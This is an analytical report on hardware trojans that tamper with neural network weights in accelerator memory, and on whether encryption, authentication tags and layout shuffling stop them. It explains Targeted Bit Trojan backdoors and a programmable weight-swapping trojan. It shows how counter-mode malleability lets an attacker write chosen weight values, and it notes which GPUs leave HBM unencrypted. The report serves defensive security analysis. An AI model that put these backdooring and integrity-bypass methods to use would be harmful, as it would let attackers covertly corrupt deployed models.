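# Does encrypting and shuffling accelerator memory stop hardware trojans that target neural network weights?

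## How accelerators store weights, and the argument for encrypting and shuffling them

A neural network computes its output by multiplying and adding numbers, including the weights it learned in training. Large networks run on accelerators, which are chips built for this arithmetic, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and tensor processing units (TPUs). An accelerator keeps most of the weights in external memory, outside the chip, so anyone who can alter that memory can alter the network. An attacker can do this with a hardware trojan, which is malicious circuitry that the attacker adds to a chip during its design or manufacture. One proposed defence is for the accelerator to encrypt whatever it writes to memory, verify whatever it reads back, and store the weights at secret, shuffled addresses. This is meant to stop a trojan from finding a chosen weight or giving it a chosen value.

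### Why weights sit outside the chip

Accelerators generally keep weights in external memory because many models' weights are too large to fit on the chip. A typical accelerator has an array of arithmetic units, some on-chip buffers, and a memory controller that manages traffic to and from external memory, usually DRAM (dynamic random-access memory, which holds each bit as a small electric charge). *Memory Trojan Attack on Neural Network Accelerators* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2019) puts typical on-chip memory at about 100 to 300 kilobytes. Data-centre GPUs have tens of megabytes or more, but a model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 14 gigabytes.

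The accelerator therefore loads a slice of one layer's weights into a buffer, multiplies them by the input data, and overwrites them with the next slice. By the time it reaches the last layer, the first layer's weights are no longer on the chip, so it has to fetch them again for the next inference (one run of the trained model on new input). Operators reduce this traffic by processing many inputs in one pass, but each pass still has to fetch the weights. A language model makes such a pass for every token, or piece of a word, that it generates.

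Inference only reads the weights, so a bit that goes wrong in memory stays wrong. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok et al., 2024), a review of the field, points out that corrupted weights can affect every later request unless something detects them, whereas training keeps updating the weights and can often recover. An attacker with circuitry on the path between memory and chip also gets a new opportunity each time the weights pass through it.

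### How a weight looks in bits

A bit flip changes a stored 0 to a 1, or the reverse. The damage depends on the number format and on which bit flips.

The int8 format stores a weight as a whole number from −128 to 127 in eight bits, and the software multiplies that number by a scale factor that many weights share. The lowest bit counts for one step and the top bit for −128. The bf16 format uses sixteen bits: one for the sign *s*, eight for the exponent *e* and seven for the mantissa *m*, which holds the digits. For ordinary values of *e* (1 to 254) the weight is

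(−1)^*s* × 2^(*e* − 127) × (1 + *m*/128).

| Format | Weight before | Bit that flips | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| int8, scale 0.01 | 0.05 (00000101) | lowest | 0.04 |
| int8, scale 0.01 | 0.05 (00000101) | top | −1.23 |
| bf16 | 0.5 (0 01111110 0000000) | lowest mantissa bit | about 0.504 |
| bf16 | 0.5 (0 01111110 0000000) | sign | −0.5 |
| bf16 | 0.5 (0 01111110 0000000) | top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10^38 |

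The flip in the last row is the dangerous one. Any bf16 weight smaller than 2 in magnitude has a 0 as its top exponent bit, and nearly all trained weights are that small. Flipping that bit multiplies an ordinary weight by 2^128 if its magnitude is below 1, and turns it into infinity or "not a number" if its magnitude is between 1 and 2. No flip in int8 has a comparable effect, because it can move a weight by at most 128 steps.

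Apart from such exponent bits, networks tolerate a good deal of random noise in their weights, and Lee and colleagues conclude that an attacker has to search for the worst-case bits. In one attack they review, the attacker ranked bits by gradient, a measure of how strongly the network's error responds to a change in each weight. Flipping between 10 and 20 bits then reduced a network with linearly quantized weights (int8 is one such format) to random guessing. Another attack targeted compressed networks, which store only their nonzero weights and the position of each. It flipped bits in the positions, so that correct values ended up in the wrong places, and 30 flips made an object detector report a chair in a picture of a person and a horse. Both attacks require full knowledge of the model, including its weights and, for the compressed network, the storage format. A shuffled layout is meant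 to hide part of this information from the attacker.

### Trojans, and how they differ from Rowhammer

A hardware trojan has two parts, a trigger and a payload. The trigger is the condition that activates the trojan, such as a rare data value or a particular sequence of inputs. The payload is the harmful action, such as leaking or changing data. The chip behaves normally until the trigger occurs, and factory tests tend to miss the trojan because the attacker picks a trigger they are unlikely to produce.

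Attackers have an opportunity to plant a hardware trojan because chip designers buy ready-made circuit blocks from third parties and send the finished design to an outside foundry. *Practical Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Memory Trojaning* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) assumes an attacker who supplies only the memory controller. *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) assumes a much better informed attacker, who works in the supply chain of a chip that already contains a trained network and so knows the architecture and all the weights. In this report, a memory trojan is a trojan in a memory chip, in the memory controller or on the path between them.

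Rowhammer is another way to alter weights, and it has been studied much more. DRAM cells lie so close together that rapid, repeated access to one row can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and flip bits there. The attacker only needs a way to make the machine access the right rows often enough, and doesn't need a malicious circuit or physical access. Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020) used Rowhammer against neural network weights in *DeepHammer*, and Lee and colleagues report that their attack flipped about 20 bits in 100 seconds or less.

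Hu and colleagues separate trojans from fault injection, the family of attacks to which Rowhammer belongs, by stealth: injected faults, they write, also degrade accuracy on legitimate inputs. That distinction doesn't hold up well. Rakin, He and Fan (2019) had already described the Targeted Bit Trojan, a method that picks the bits to flip together with a trigger pattern for the input. After the flips the network still performs normally on ordinary inputs and misbehaves only when the pattern is present. (This "trojan" lives in the weights and involves no malicious circuit, despite the name.)

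A better-supported difference is that a hardware trojan can target more bits than a Rowhammer attacker can. Rowhammer flips only vulnerable memory cells, so the attacker must get the right weight bit stored in one of them. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021) found that software simulations of weight tampering are often unrealistic for reasons like this, including how the system allocates bits in memory. A circuit on the data path doesn't have this constraint. As Zhao and colleagues note, the memory controller has the type, address and value of every request. In principle, a trojan's designer can therefore pick any bit that passes through and flip it during a single read. The stored copy stays intact, so a later inspection of the memory finds nothing wrong.

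An attacker must settle a trojan's circuit design before the chip ships, quite possibly before anyone has trained the model that will run on it, and the circuit must be small enough to escape notice. Rowhammer studies are therefore good evidence of how much harm a few well-chosen bit flips can do, but they don't reliably show which flips a trojan could make. *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* places its trojans in the computing circuitry and offers only an expectation that one aimed at the weights should have an impact similar to fault injection or a software trojan.

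### The parts of the defence

Encryption uses a secret key to turn readable data (plaintext) into data that looks random (ciphertext). In a protected accelerator, an encryption engine encrypts all data sent out to memory and decrypts it on the way back. The key stays in a register on the chip, and the scheme depends on keeping that key secret.

Encryption hides data but does not by itself reveal that someone has changed it. To detect changes, the accelerator attaches an authentication tag to each block of data, a short checksum that nobody can compute without a secret key. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Xuan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the chip computes the tag when it writes a block, recomputes it when it reads the block back, and compares the two to check whether the data changed in between.

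In *SeDA* (2025), an accelerator design, the chip computes the tag over the data block, the block's physical address and a version number. Including the address prevents an attacker from moving a valid block and its tag to another address. *GuardNN* (2020) defines the version number as a count for each block that goes up by one with every write. Without this number, an attacker could put back old data with its old, still valid tag, which is called a replay attack.

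On ordinary processors, the version numbers take up external memory and need protection there, which adds a lot of overhead. Accelerators can often avoid this because their memory traffic follows a fixed schedule. *MGX* (2020) generates the numbers on the chip, uses one tag for a large amount of data, and reports an overhead below 1 percent for both inference and training. Weights are easy to handle because they change only when someone loads or trains a model, so *GuardNN* tracks them with a single counter of weight updates.

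Layout randomization stores the weights at secret, shuffled memory addresses. The accelerator has the permutation and can undo it, but someone who watches the memory, or who knows how the standard software lays out a model, should not be able to tell which address holds which weight. Designers can shuffle individual weights or, with less overhead, swap whole rows and columns of a weight matrix.

### The argument in numbered premises

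Put together, with the conclusion last, the case for the defence runs as follows.

1. The trojan has access only to encrypted memory.
2. Encryption turns a chosen bit flip into random corruption, since the attacker cannot predict what the altered ciphertext will decrypt to.
3. Integrity checks catch the corruption before the accelerator computes with it.
4. A shuffled layout hides where any chosen weight lies.
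5. So no targeted change to the model succeeds.

Premise 1 is an assumption about where the trojan is. As in most work on secure accelerators, Xuan and colleagues trust everything on the accelerator chip and distrust everything outside it. Their attacker can monitor, modify or replay any data in external memory or on the external buses. This threat model covers a trojan in a memory chip, but it may not cover one in the memory controller, which is commonly part of the accelerator chip. In that case, it matters which side of the encryption engine the trojan is on. Many data-centre GPUs have their memory stacked inside the same package, and some security designs trust such memory and leave it unprotected. Sealing the package stops an attacker from clipping a probe onto the bus, but it doesn't stop a trojan that was already in the memory die when the manufacturer sealed it.

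Premise 2 is true of some ways of applying a cipher but false of others, including the counter mode that secure accelerator designs typically use. Even where it is true, random corruption can be severe. If a bf16 weight decrypts to sixteen random bits, its magnitude has a one in two chance of being at least 2 and a one in four chance of being at least 2^65, counting infinities and NaNs in both cases. Networks tolerate small random noise, but these errors can be much larger. A random int8 weight, by contrast, stays within its usual range.

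The argument depends mostly on premise 3. If the accelerator rejects every altered block before using it, it hardly matters whether the alteration was random or chosen, or whether the attacker knew which weight it hit. Premises 2 and 4 matter when a designer leaves out the tags to save memory traffic, or when altered data passes the check anyway.

Premise 4 has the least support. Researchers proposed shuffling mainly to stop people from stealing models, and Lee and colleagues list it as a lower-overhead alternative to encryption, not an addition to it. They also say it gives no protection against fault injection. This isn't decisive, because they were judging shuffling alone and the argument here combines it with two other measures. Still, a random bit flip alters a shuffled matrix too, and a secret layout can at most keep the attacker from knowing which bit to target.

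### What "defeats" could mean

Whether the combination defeats a memory trojan also depends on the standard for success, and there are at least three in play.

The weakest goal for a defence is to prevent an attacker from making a chosen change. Hu and colleagues distinguish targeted attacks, which make the network give an answer the attacker chose, from untargeted ones, which only make its answers wrong. A defence that reduces every attack to the untargeted kind prevents an attacker from getting a particular face accepted at a checkpoint, for example. But an untargeted attack may still leave the network useless, and people may not notice for a while.

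A stricter standard is to detect any change, chosen or random, before it affects an output. Only the integrity check can meet this standard, because encryption and shuffling make tampering less precise but don't detect it.

The third standard is availability, which means keeping the system running. Detection can undermine it. If the accelerator halts whenever a tag fails to match, it prevents chosen changes and detects random ones, but a trojan can stop it by flipping any bit, without knowing the key, the layout or the model.

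Premise 5 covers only the first of these, premise 3 adds the second if it holds, and none of the five premises covers the third. How much this gap matters depends on where the accelerator is used. In a data centre, a halted accelerator costs money until someone replaces the board. In an autonomous car, one of Lee and colleagues' examples, failing to decide in time can itself cause harm.

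## What a memory trojan can do, and from which position

Whether the trojan has access only to encrypted memory (premise 1) depends on where the attacker puts the circuit, and how much protection this gives depends on what the circuit needs to read. The best worked-out example is a memory-controller trojan that Zhao and colleagues designed in 2019 and Hu and colleagues extended in 2020. It stays inactive until the accelerator processes a particular picture, then corrupts the network's answer or, in the later version, replaces it with one the attacker chose.

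### A trojan that waits for a picture

In both papers, the attacker supplies only the memory controller and knows nothing about the network that will run on the finished chip, so the trojan's only source of information is the memory traffic.

The trojan first locates the input image, because checking all memory traffic for a trigger would waste power and cause false alarms. The image makes up about 1 percent or less of the data that the accelerator reads. The rest is weights and feature maps, the intermediate results (or activations) that each layer passes to the next. To find the image, the trojan tracks the ratio of reads to writes, which drops sharply when an image classifier finishes its last layer, and treats the next data to arrive as a new image.

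The trigger image is a fractal, such as the Sierpinski carpet, a pattern of square holes that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Each memory read delivers 64 bytes, which the trojan treats as a tile of 8 by 8 pixels. Recognition then takes four steps:

1. The circuit turns each pixel black or white and counts the black ones.
2. It keeps the first tile whose count is close to a preset value as a reference.
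3. It compares later tiles that have a similar count with the reference, pixel by pixel, and marks a tile as similar if about 90 percent of the pixels match.
4. It activates the payload once the number of similar tiles passes a threshold.

A fixed marker in one corner of the picture would be simpler for the trojan to detect, but camera noise, cropping and resizing could destroy it. The repeating pattern survives these changes quite well. In tests by Hu and colleagues, the trigger worked almost every time after light cropping, rotation and blurring, and 91 percent of the time when they combined heavy cropping with larger rotations and blur.

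Ordinary pictures rarely set off the trojan. Zhao and colleagues ran its detector on 1.28 million photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. Their table lists a false-trigger rate of 2 × 10^-4, or roughly 256 photographs. Their text gives a rate ten times higher, 0.2 percent, but Hu and colleagues repeat the table's figure. With a second reference pattern, there were no false triggers.

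### From wrong answers to chosen answers

The simpler payload sets random parts of the feature maps to zero as the accelerator writes them to memory. It needs only extra gates at the controller's output registers and adds no delay. Hu and colleagues found that zeroing 30 percent of the data in the convolutional layers, which pick out local patterns in an image, cut the accuracy of the ResNet classifier by 95 percent. In the fully connected layers near the output, accuracy fell almost in proportion to the share of data zeroed, so an attacker could control the damage fairly precisely.

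Forcing a chosen answer is harder. A trojan could store a picture of the desired object in the controller and swap it in, but a 224 by 224 pixel picture would take up about 0.085 square millimetres, nearly forty times the area of the final trojan. Shrinking the picture to 32 by 32 pixels or less made the attack almost useless.

Hu and colleagues therefore used an adversarial patch, a small image optimized to make a classifier give an answer the attacker chose whenever the patch appears in a picture. Their patch measured 16 by 16 pixels and worked less than 2 percent of the time by itself. The trojan makes the patch effective by blanking the area around it. It sets 256 consecutive memory requests to zero and puts the patch in the middle. With this blanking, the four models used to make the patches gave the attacker's chosen label, out of 1,000 possible labels, more than 80 percent of the time,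 and four other models did so more than 60 percent of the time.

The result on unseen models is somewhat limited, since all four were deeper or shallower versions of the training models. For example, VGG16 and VGG19 counted as unseen after training on VGG11. Both papers also rely on simulation. The researchers wrote the circuit in a hardware description language to estimate its size, and simulated its effect on the networks in software.

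The untargeted version is estimated to take about 807 square micrometres, or 0.09 percent of the memory controller, and the targeted version about 2,161, or 0.24 percent. On a chip the size of Google's first TPU, the targeted version would occupy less than a thousandth of 1 percent of the area.

### Why this trojan leaves the weights alone

The untargeted version corrupts activations, and the targeted version corrupts the input image. Hu and colleagues point out that neither changes the weights, so the network works normally again once the attack ends.

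This choice of target explains why the attacker needs no information about the model. Zeroing random activations does damage regardless of what they represent, and a patch optimized on some image classifiers often works on others. Changing a weight usefully, however, requires knowing which weight to change. Still, the targeted version shows that a trojan can replace data on its way from memory to the chip, which a weight attack would also need to do, and weights travel by the same route.

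A defence therefore has to cover more than the weights. Shuffling them would have no effect on this trojan, because it does not search for weights.

Encryption would do more if the accelerator encrypted all data before it reached the trojaned controller. The circuit could still detect a new image from the reads and writes, but it could no longer recognize the image. Secure accelerators make encryption depend on the memory address, so two identical tiles become unrelated ciphertext and their encrypted pixels match only by chance. The probability that two random tiles agree on at least 57 of their 64 pixels, roughly the threshold that Hu and colleagues used, is less than one in 10 billion. The patch would also fail, because the accelerator would decrypt it into noise.

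The zeroing attack still partly works. If the trojan overwrites ciphertext with zeros and the accelerator doesn't verify the data, the feature map decrypts to wrong values and the network's accuracy drops. The attacker can no longer use an image as the trigger but could use something cruder, such as a count of memory requests. Hu and colleagues consider circuit-level triggers like this hard to control precisely, which is a problem for an attacker who wants to fool one camera at one moment but matters much less if the goal is just to make the system fail.

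### Choosing which weights to change

A trojan that targets weights needs a list of changes and a circuit that makes them. Researchers have demonstrated both, but the circuit was in the accelerator's computing logic, not its memory system.

For the list, the attacker could use the Targeted Bit Trojan. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *TBT*, designed it to plant its backdoor, the hidden response to a trigger pattern, by changing only the network's last layer. It works as follows:

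1. The attacker ranks the neurons feeding the last layer by gradient and keeps those with the most influence on the target class, the answer that the attacker wants.
2. The attacker optimizes a small image pattern that drives these neurons to large values.
3. The attacker retrains only the weights that connect these neurons to the output. The training rewards the correct label on ordinary images and the target label on images that contain the pattern.
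4. The attacker compares the old and new weights in binary. The bits that differ are the ones to flip.

If *x* is an ordinary image with correct label *t*, and *x'* is the same image with the pattern and target label *t'*, the retraining in step 3 in effect minimizes

error(*f*(*x*), *t*) + error(*f*(*x'*), *t'*),

where *f* is the network. The first term keeps the backdoor hidden and the second makes it work.

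On a ResNet-18 network with 88 million weight bits, flipping 84 bits made the network assign 92 percent of test images containing the pattern to the target class. The attack was not completely hidden, because accuracy on ordinary images fell for every target class, from 91.9 percent in the unmodified network to at most 91.68 percent.

Rakin and colleagues assumed that the attacker would use Rowhammer to make the flips, but a hardware trojan could use the same list.

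### A circuit that swaps weights

*Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2023) describes the closest thing to a complete weight-targeting trojan. The trojan is programmable, so the attacker can supply the list of changes after the chip has shipped and the model has been trained.

The attack has four stages. Someone in the supply chain adds a dormant circuit to the accelerator. Once the chip is in use, the attacker obtains the trained model, for example by extracting it from a device, and computes a backdoor that changes as few weights as possible. The attacker then loads the new values into the circuit through a hidden programming interface, perhaps with an over-the-air update or during a visit to a workshop. From then on, the circuit compares incoming data with its list of weights to replace and substitutes the new values when it finds a match. It has no effect on other models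 because their data doesn't match the list.

Warnecke and colleagues implanted this trojan in the design of a commercial Xilinx accelerator that ran a traffic-sign classifier. The trojan replaced 30 weights, and the network then classified stop signs as right-of-way signs whenever a pattern covered 6.25 percent of the image. The trojan enlarged the accelerator circuit by 0.24 percent and didn't slow it down.

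This is strong evidence that the attack is possible, but at a small scale. The 30 weights were 0.069 percent of the total, which implies a network of about 43,000 weights. A model with 7 billion weights is more than 150,000 times larger, and neither study shows how many changes it would take to plant a useful backdoor in a model that size. The attacker also needs access twice, once in the supply chain and once to the device in use. Warnecke and colleagues concede that this takes significant capabilities, and they have in mind attackers such as nation-states and multinational corporations.

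### What the circuit has to know

The attacker needs the trained weights to choose the changes. Rakin and colleagues assume complete knowledge of the weights, the network's structure and the number format, plus a small batch of sample images (128 in one experiment), but not the training data. This requirement is easy to meet if the developer has published the model, but hard if the developer keeps it secret. Later fine-tuning can also make the chosen bit flips out of date. Warnecke and colleagues say that earlier attacks with few changes work only for one specific set of weights, and they aimed to make their backdoor survive small updates.

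The circuit then has to find the chosen weights in the traffic, by either their contents or their addresses. The trojan in the Xilinx accelerator recognizes them by their contents, so it doesn't matter where the software has put the model. Encryption prevents this if the circuit sees only ciphertext, but the circuit can still look for a weight at its usual address. Shuffling the layout is supposed to make addresses useless too, but without encryption the circuit can still recognize a weight by its value. This is probably the best argument for combining the two measures.

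A circuit that goes by address has to act while the target model is loaded, because the same address can hold different data at different times. If it acts at the wrong time, it will corrupt something else and may be detected. A weight backdoor makes timing easier in one respect than it was for Zhao and colleagues, whose circuit had to recognize the trigger picture itself. With a backdoor in the weights, the network recognizes the trigger, so the trojan can make the same substitutions on every run. The network will behave more or less normally until it receives an input containing the pattern. Encryption prevents Zhao and colleagues' circuit from recognizing the picture, but it doesn't affect a trigger that works inside the network after decryption.

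Storage is unlikely to be the obstacle. The address of one bit in 80 gigabytes of memory takes 40 bits, so a list of 84 flips fits in 420 bytes. The targeted trojan of Hu and colleagues already stores a larger patch, which takes 768 bytes at three bytes per pixel. But that patch sits in read-only memory that the attacker fills at manufacture. A list that the attacker loads later would need writable storage, which takes up more area.

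No published experiment appears to have tested a weight-targeting trojan against memory that is both encrypted and shuffled. The accelerators that Zhao, Hu and their colleagues simulated had neither protection. Warnecke and colleagues put their circuit where memory encryption would make no difference. Jin, Wen and colleagues (2024) describe the attacks reviewed in *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* as mainly laboratory work on standard datasets. The case for the combined defence therefore rests on reasoning about its parts, and testing them together could reveal problems that this reasoning misses.

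### Five places to put the circuit

Data travels from the memory die across a module or bus, then through the memory controller, the encryption engine and the on-chip buffers to the arithmetic units. The table assumes that the accelerator encrypts all its memory traffic. "Below" the engine means on the memory side, and "above" means on the computing side.

| Position of the trojan | Does it see plaintext? | What else it sees | Does encryption help? |
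|---|---|---|---|
| Memory die | No | Requests to that die | Yes |
| Memory module or bus interposer | No | Requests on that bus | Yes |
| Controller, below the engine | No | Type, address and order of all requests it handles | Yes, but only for contents |
| Controller, above the engine | Yes | The same | No |
| Compute die (buffers or arithmetic units) | Yes | Intermediate results | No |

A trojan in a memory die has access to the least information. It receives row and column numbers, which the memory controller has translated from software addresses. It may also see only part of each weight. On a typical server memory module, eight chips each supply eight bits of every 64-bit word, so one chip may hold the upper halves of some bf16 weights and another the lower halves. Without encryption, a trojan in the chip with the upper halves can still do harm, because those halves contain the sign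 and the top exponent bit.

An interposer is hardware inserted between the memory and the processor. It can read whole words and every request on its bus. Unlike the other circuits in the table, it doesn't require access to a chip factory, since anyone with physical access to the machine could in principle install one.

The controller below the encryption engine is the best position for an attacker who has to work with ciphertext. A trojan there can observe the full pattern of requests and corrupt any block, but it can't read the blocks' contents.

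A trojan on the other side of the engine receives weights that the accelerator has already decrypted and, if it uses authentication tags, verified. The trojan can change a weight after the check without the memory protection detecting it. Warnecke and colleagues similarly say that cryptographic checks on the model are ineffective against their own trojan because the model never changes outside the accelerator.

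Neither accelerator in the two memory-controller papers has an encryption engine, so the attacker could be on either side of one if it were added. If the chip designer puts an independently made engine between the controller and the rest of the chip, premise 1 holds. If the purchased controller block includes the engine, premise 1 fails, because the attacker then supplies the circuit that holds the key. The most practical lesson for a chip designer may be that the engine should come from a different supplier than the controller and sit on the computing side of the controller.

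A trojan in the compute die can change a network's output without altering its weights. *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* instead modified the circuits that compute individual neurons. Changing an average of 0.03 percent of the neurons in one layer was enough to make small digit-recognition networks assign a chosen input to a chosen class, with no visible effect on the test data. No form of memory protection addresses this attack, and designs such as *GuardNN* exclude it from their threat model by requiring a trusted manufacturer for the accelerator.

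### Which accelerators encrypt their memory

All of this assumes that the accelerator encrypts its memory. Many data-centre GPUs in use today apparently don't, even with their security features switched on.

The relevant feature is confidential computing, which protects a customer's data from whoever operates the machine. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how it works on two recent generations of NVIDIA's chips. The processor places encrypted data in a shared area of its own memory. The GPU fetches the data, decrypts it, checks its authentication tag and stores it in the GPU's protected memory. Data leaving the GPU goes through the same process in reverse. The encryption covers the paths into and out of the GPU, but the links between GPUs are encrypted only on Blackwell.

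Nertney and Mandakolathur don't explicitly say whether the data is encrypted again inside GPU memory. Tinfoil (2026), a company that works with confidential computing, says that data in the GPU cores and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is unencrypted. HBM is the stacked DRAM inside the GPU's package that holds the weights during inference. The GPU protects it by blocking access from the host processor and other GPUs. This keeps out malicious software but can't protect against a circuit that is already inside the memory.

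Tinfoil describes a threat model in which an attacker can read and write any data outside the die, so the system must encrypt and authenticate all of it. By that standard, HBM should count as outside because it consists of separate dies, but in practice the trusted boundary is the package. All of an HBM stack's data passes through the logic die at the bottom, and a trojan in that die would be inside the trusted boundary.

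Premise 1 therefore fails on these GPUs. A trojan in the HBM or in the controller would have access to plaintext weights and could recognize them by value, much as the trojan in the Xilinx accelerator does. The startup checks that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe probably wouldn't expose it. They confirm the GPU's identity with a built-in key and verify that NVIDIA has signed the firmware, so a genuine GPU with genuine firmware would pass both checks even if its memory contained a trojan.

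NVIDIA doesn't claim to solve this problem. Nertney and Mandakolathur list basic physical attacks, such as interposers on the PCIe link or on DDR memory, as threats the system should resist, and they put sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service out of scope. They don't discuss trojans in the memory supply chain. Leaving the HBM unencrypted also helps performance, since, as Tinfoil notes, there is almost no penalty once the data is on the GPU.

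NVIDIA's product page *Confidential AI Solutions* says that the newest generation, the Vera Rubin NVL72, protects GPU execution, memory and register states. The NVL72 is a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs that form a single protected system. The page's wording could mean encryption or the same kind of access control as before.

The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition encrypts transactions between the GPU and its external video memory, according to the release notes for NVIDIA's confidential computing software (NVIDIA, 2025). The notes list no such encryption for Hopper GPUs or for the B200, a larger Blackwell chip. The difference makes sense because the RTX card's memory chips are on the circuit board, where a probe could reach them, while the other GPUs have HBM inside the package.

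These documents cover only one vendor, though the dominant one. AMD, Google, Amazon and Intel design their own accelerators and may treat memory differently.

The RTX card is thus the clearest example here of a shipped accelerator for which premise 1 could hold, at least against a trojan in the memory chips or on the board. But NVIDIA mentions only encryption in this context, not authentication tags. If the card has none, its protection against tampering depends on what the cipher does to a flipped bit.

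## Whether encryption turns a chosen flip into random corruption

Premise 2 is that an attacker who flips a bit of encrypted data cannot predict what the result will decrypt to. Whether this is true depends on the mode of operation, the procedure for applying a cipher to more data than it can process in one step. In counter mode, the usual choice in secure accelerator designs, flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the weight and changes nothing else. In XTS mode, common in the memory encryption of ordinary processors, one flip scrambles 16 bytes. The accelerator is assumed for now to have no authentication tags, so it computes with whatever it decrypts.

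Both modes normally use the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a cipher that turns one 16-byte block into another under a secret key. If one input bit changes, about half of the 128 output bits change, and nobody without the key can predict which. XTS passes the data itself through the cipher, while counter mode passes only an address and a version number through it and then combines the output with the data.

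### Counter mode leaves the flip where it was

In counter mode, the encryption engine computes a pad from the key *K*, the data's address and its version number. It then XORs the pad with the plaintext *P* to get the ciphertext *C*:

pad = *E_K*(address, version)

*C* = *P* XOR pad

*E_K* stands for AES encryption with the key *K*. XOR compares two strings of bits and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. XORing with the same pad twice restores the original bits, so the engine decrypts by computing *P* = *C* XOR pad.

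Now suppose that a trojan XORs the ciphertext with a mask *D*, which has a 1 in each position that the attacker wants to flip. The accelerator then decrypts

(*C* XOR *D*) XOR pad = *P* XOR *D*.

The pad cancels out, and the weight changes in exactly the positions the attacker chose. This property is called malleability. For example, take an int8 weight of +3 and an arbitrary pad:

| | Bits | Value |
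|---|---|---|
| Weight | 00000011 | +3 |
| Pad | 10110100 | |
| Ciphertext | 10110111 | |
| Ciphertext after the top bit flips | 00110111 | |
| Decrypted weight | 10000011 | −125 |

The attacker doesn't need to know the key, the pad or the weight's value to flip a chosen bit. In int8, flipping the top bit always moves a weight by 128 steps, down if the weight was zero or positive and up if it was negative. An attacker can also flip the top exponent bit of a bf16 weight without knowing any of these.

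A list of flips prepared for unencrypted memory also works unchanged. For example, applying Rakin and colleagues' 84 flips to the ciphertext would plant the same backdoor.

Dworkin (2001), in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation Methods and Techniques*, defines counter mode as one of five confidentiality modes, so it is meant to keep data secret, not to prevent changes. None of this is a flaw in AES. Wang, Kotra and colleagues (2024), in *Counter-light Memory Encryption*, point out that an attacker can flip a specific bit in counter mode, and say that it therefore needs stronger authentication tags.

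### Writing a chosen value into a public model

An attacker who knows the old weight can also choose the new one. If *P* is the current weight and *P\** is the weight the attacker wants, the trojan replaces the ciphertext with

*C\** = *C* XOR *P* XOR *P\**.

When the accelerator XORs the altered ciphertext with the pad, the pad and the original value *P* cancel out, leaving the attacker's chosen value *P\**. For instance, to turn +3 into −5, the attacker computes 00000011 XOR 11111011 = 11111000 and flips the top five bits of the ciphertext.

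Many developers publish their models' weights, so an attacker will often know *P*. The mask *P* XOR *P\** doesn't depend on the pad, so it still works if the accelerator restarts with a new key or rewrites the weights under a new version number. The attacker can therefore compute all the masks in advance on an ordinary computer. The trojan only has to store them and XOR them into the passing data. To replace 30 weights, as Warnecke and colleagues' trojan did, it would need 30 masks and the addresses to apply them to.

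The attack has three main requirements:

- The attacker must know the exact bits in memory. A published model file may not be enough, because the software that loads it can convert the weights to another number format or pack them differently.
- The attacker must know which weight is at which address, because the circuit can't recognize encrypted weights by their contents.
- The trojan must be on the path that those weights take, and it must act while the target model is loaded.

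Approximate knowledge of the weights is sometimes enough. Suppose the operator has fine-tuned a public model, changing the weight from +3 to +4, but the attacker still thinks it is +3 and wants −5. The mask from the example above produces −4, which is close to the target. Small errors in the attacker's guess can matter more around zero, because 0 and −1 differ in every bit of int8. If the attacker expects 0 and wants +100, but the weight is actually −1, the result is −101.

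How easily an attacker can learn the addresses depends on the device. An embedded device may load the same model into the same place every time, so the attacker could learn the addresses by studying an identical unit. On a shared data-centre machine, the addresses may change each time the software loads the model. Layout randomization is meant to make them unpredictable on every device. If an accelerator uses counter mode without tags, the secret layout is the main remaining obstacle to a chosen change, so the argument depends on premise 4 much more than it first appears to.

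Known data can also endanger secrecy if the designer reuses a pad. One AES operation produces 16 bytes of pad, and memory blocks are often 64 bytes long, so a designer might use the same pad for the whole block. *SeDA* describes an attack on such designs. The attacker guesses the most common value in the block, often zero, and XORs it with the most common ciphertext value to get the pad, then uses the pad to decrypt the rest of the block.

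*SeDA* prevents this attack by XORing the shared pad with a different round key, an intermediate key that AES derives from the main key, for each 16-byte segment. The data remains just as malleable, however, and public weights may weaken the fix. In the basic version, the XOR of any two segments' pads equals the XOR of two round keys, which is the same in every block. Someone who knows the weights in one block could compute these values, then use them to decrypt the rest of any other block in which they know the contents of one segment.

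### What one flip did to a small network

Santriaji, Algary and colleagues (2023), in *Work in Progress*, measured how much harm a flip can do when counter mode preserves its position. They trained a network with 34,720 weights on the MNIST handwritten digits and stored the weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers. For each bit position, they flipped that bit in a randomly chosen weight, measured the network's accuracy, and repeated this more than 1,000 times.

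A single flip in the position labeled bit 1 did the most harm, cutting accuracy from 98 percent to 16.5 percent. Flips in bits 0, 6 and 7 could also bring accuracy below 80 percent. No flip in any other position, including all the mantissa bits, lowered accuracy by more than 5 percent.

The paper describes the number format incorrectly. It lists one sign bit, nine exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits, which add up to 33. The exponent has eight bits and no separate sign bit. Bit 1, which the paper calls the exponent's sign bit, is its top bit and the most dangerous one to flip in bf16.

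The format also helps explain why flipping bits 2 to 5 did little harm, which surprised Santriaji and colleagues because these are high exponent bits. Any weight with a magnitude between 1/128 and 2 already has a 1 in all four positions. Flipping one of them to 0 makes the weight at least 256 times smaller, and a network can usually cope with losing one weight. Bits 6 and 7 are often 0, and flipping one to 1 makes the weight 16 or 4 times larger, respectively. The researchers attribute the limited harm from bits 2 to 5 to the network's activation function, the simple operation that each neuron applies to its result.

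An attacker can use this result without knowing any of the weights, as long as they know that a stretch of memory holds floating-point weights and where each number begins. The experiment also picked weights at random, whereas a trojan's designer could pick the most damaging ones.

The network was tiny by current standards, but a single flip can have large effects in other networks too. Hong, in a dissertation on hardware attacks against deep learning systems, found that one carefully chosen flip can reduce accuracy by up to 100 percent. Half of a network's weights had at least one bit whose flip lowered accuracy by more than 10 percent.

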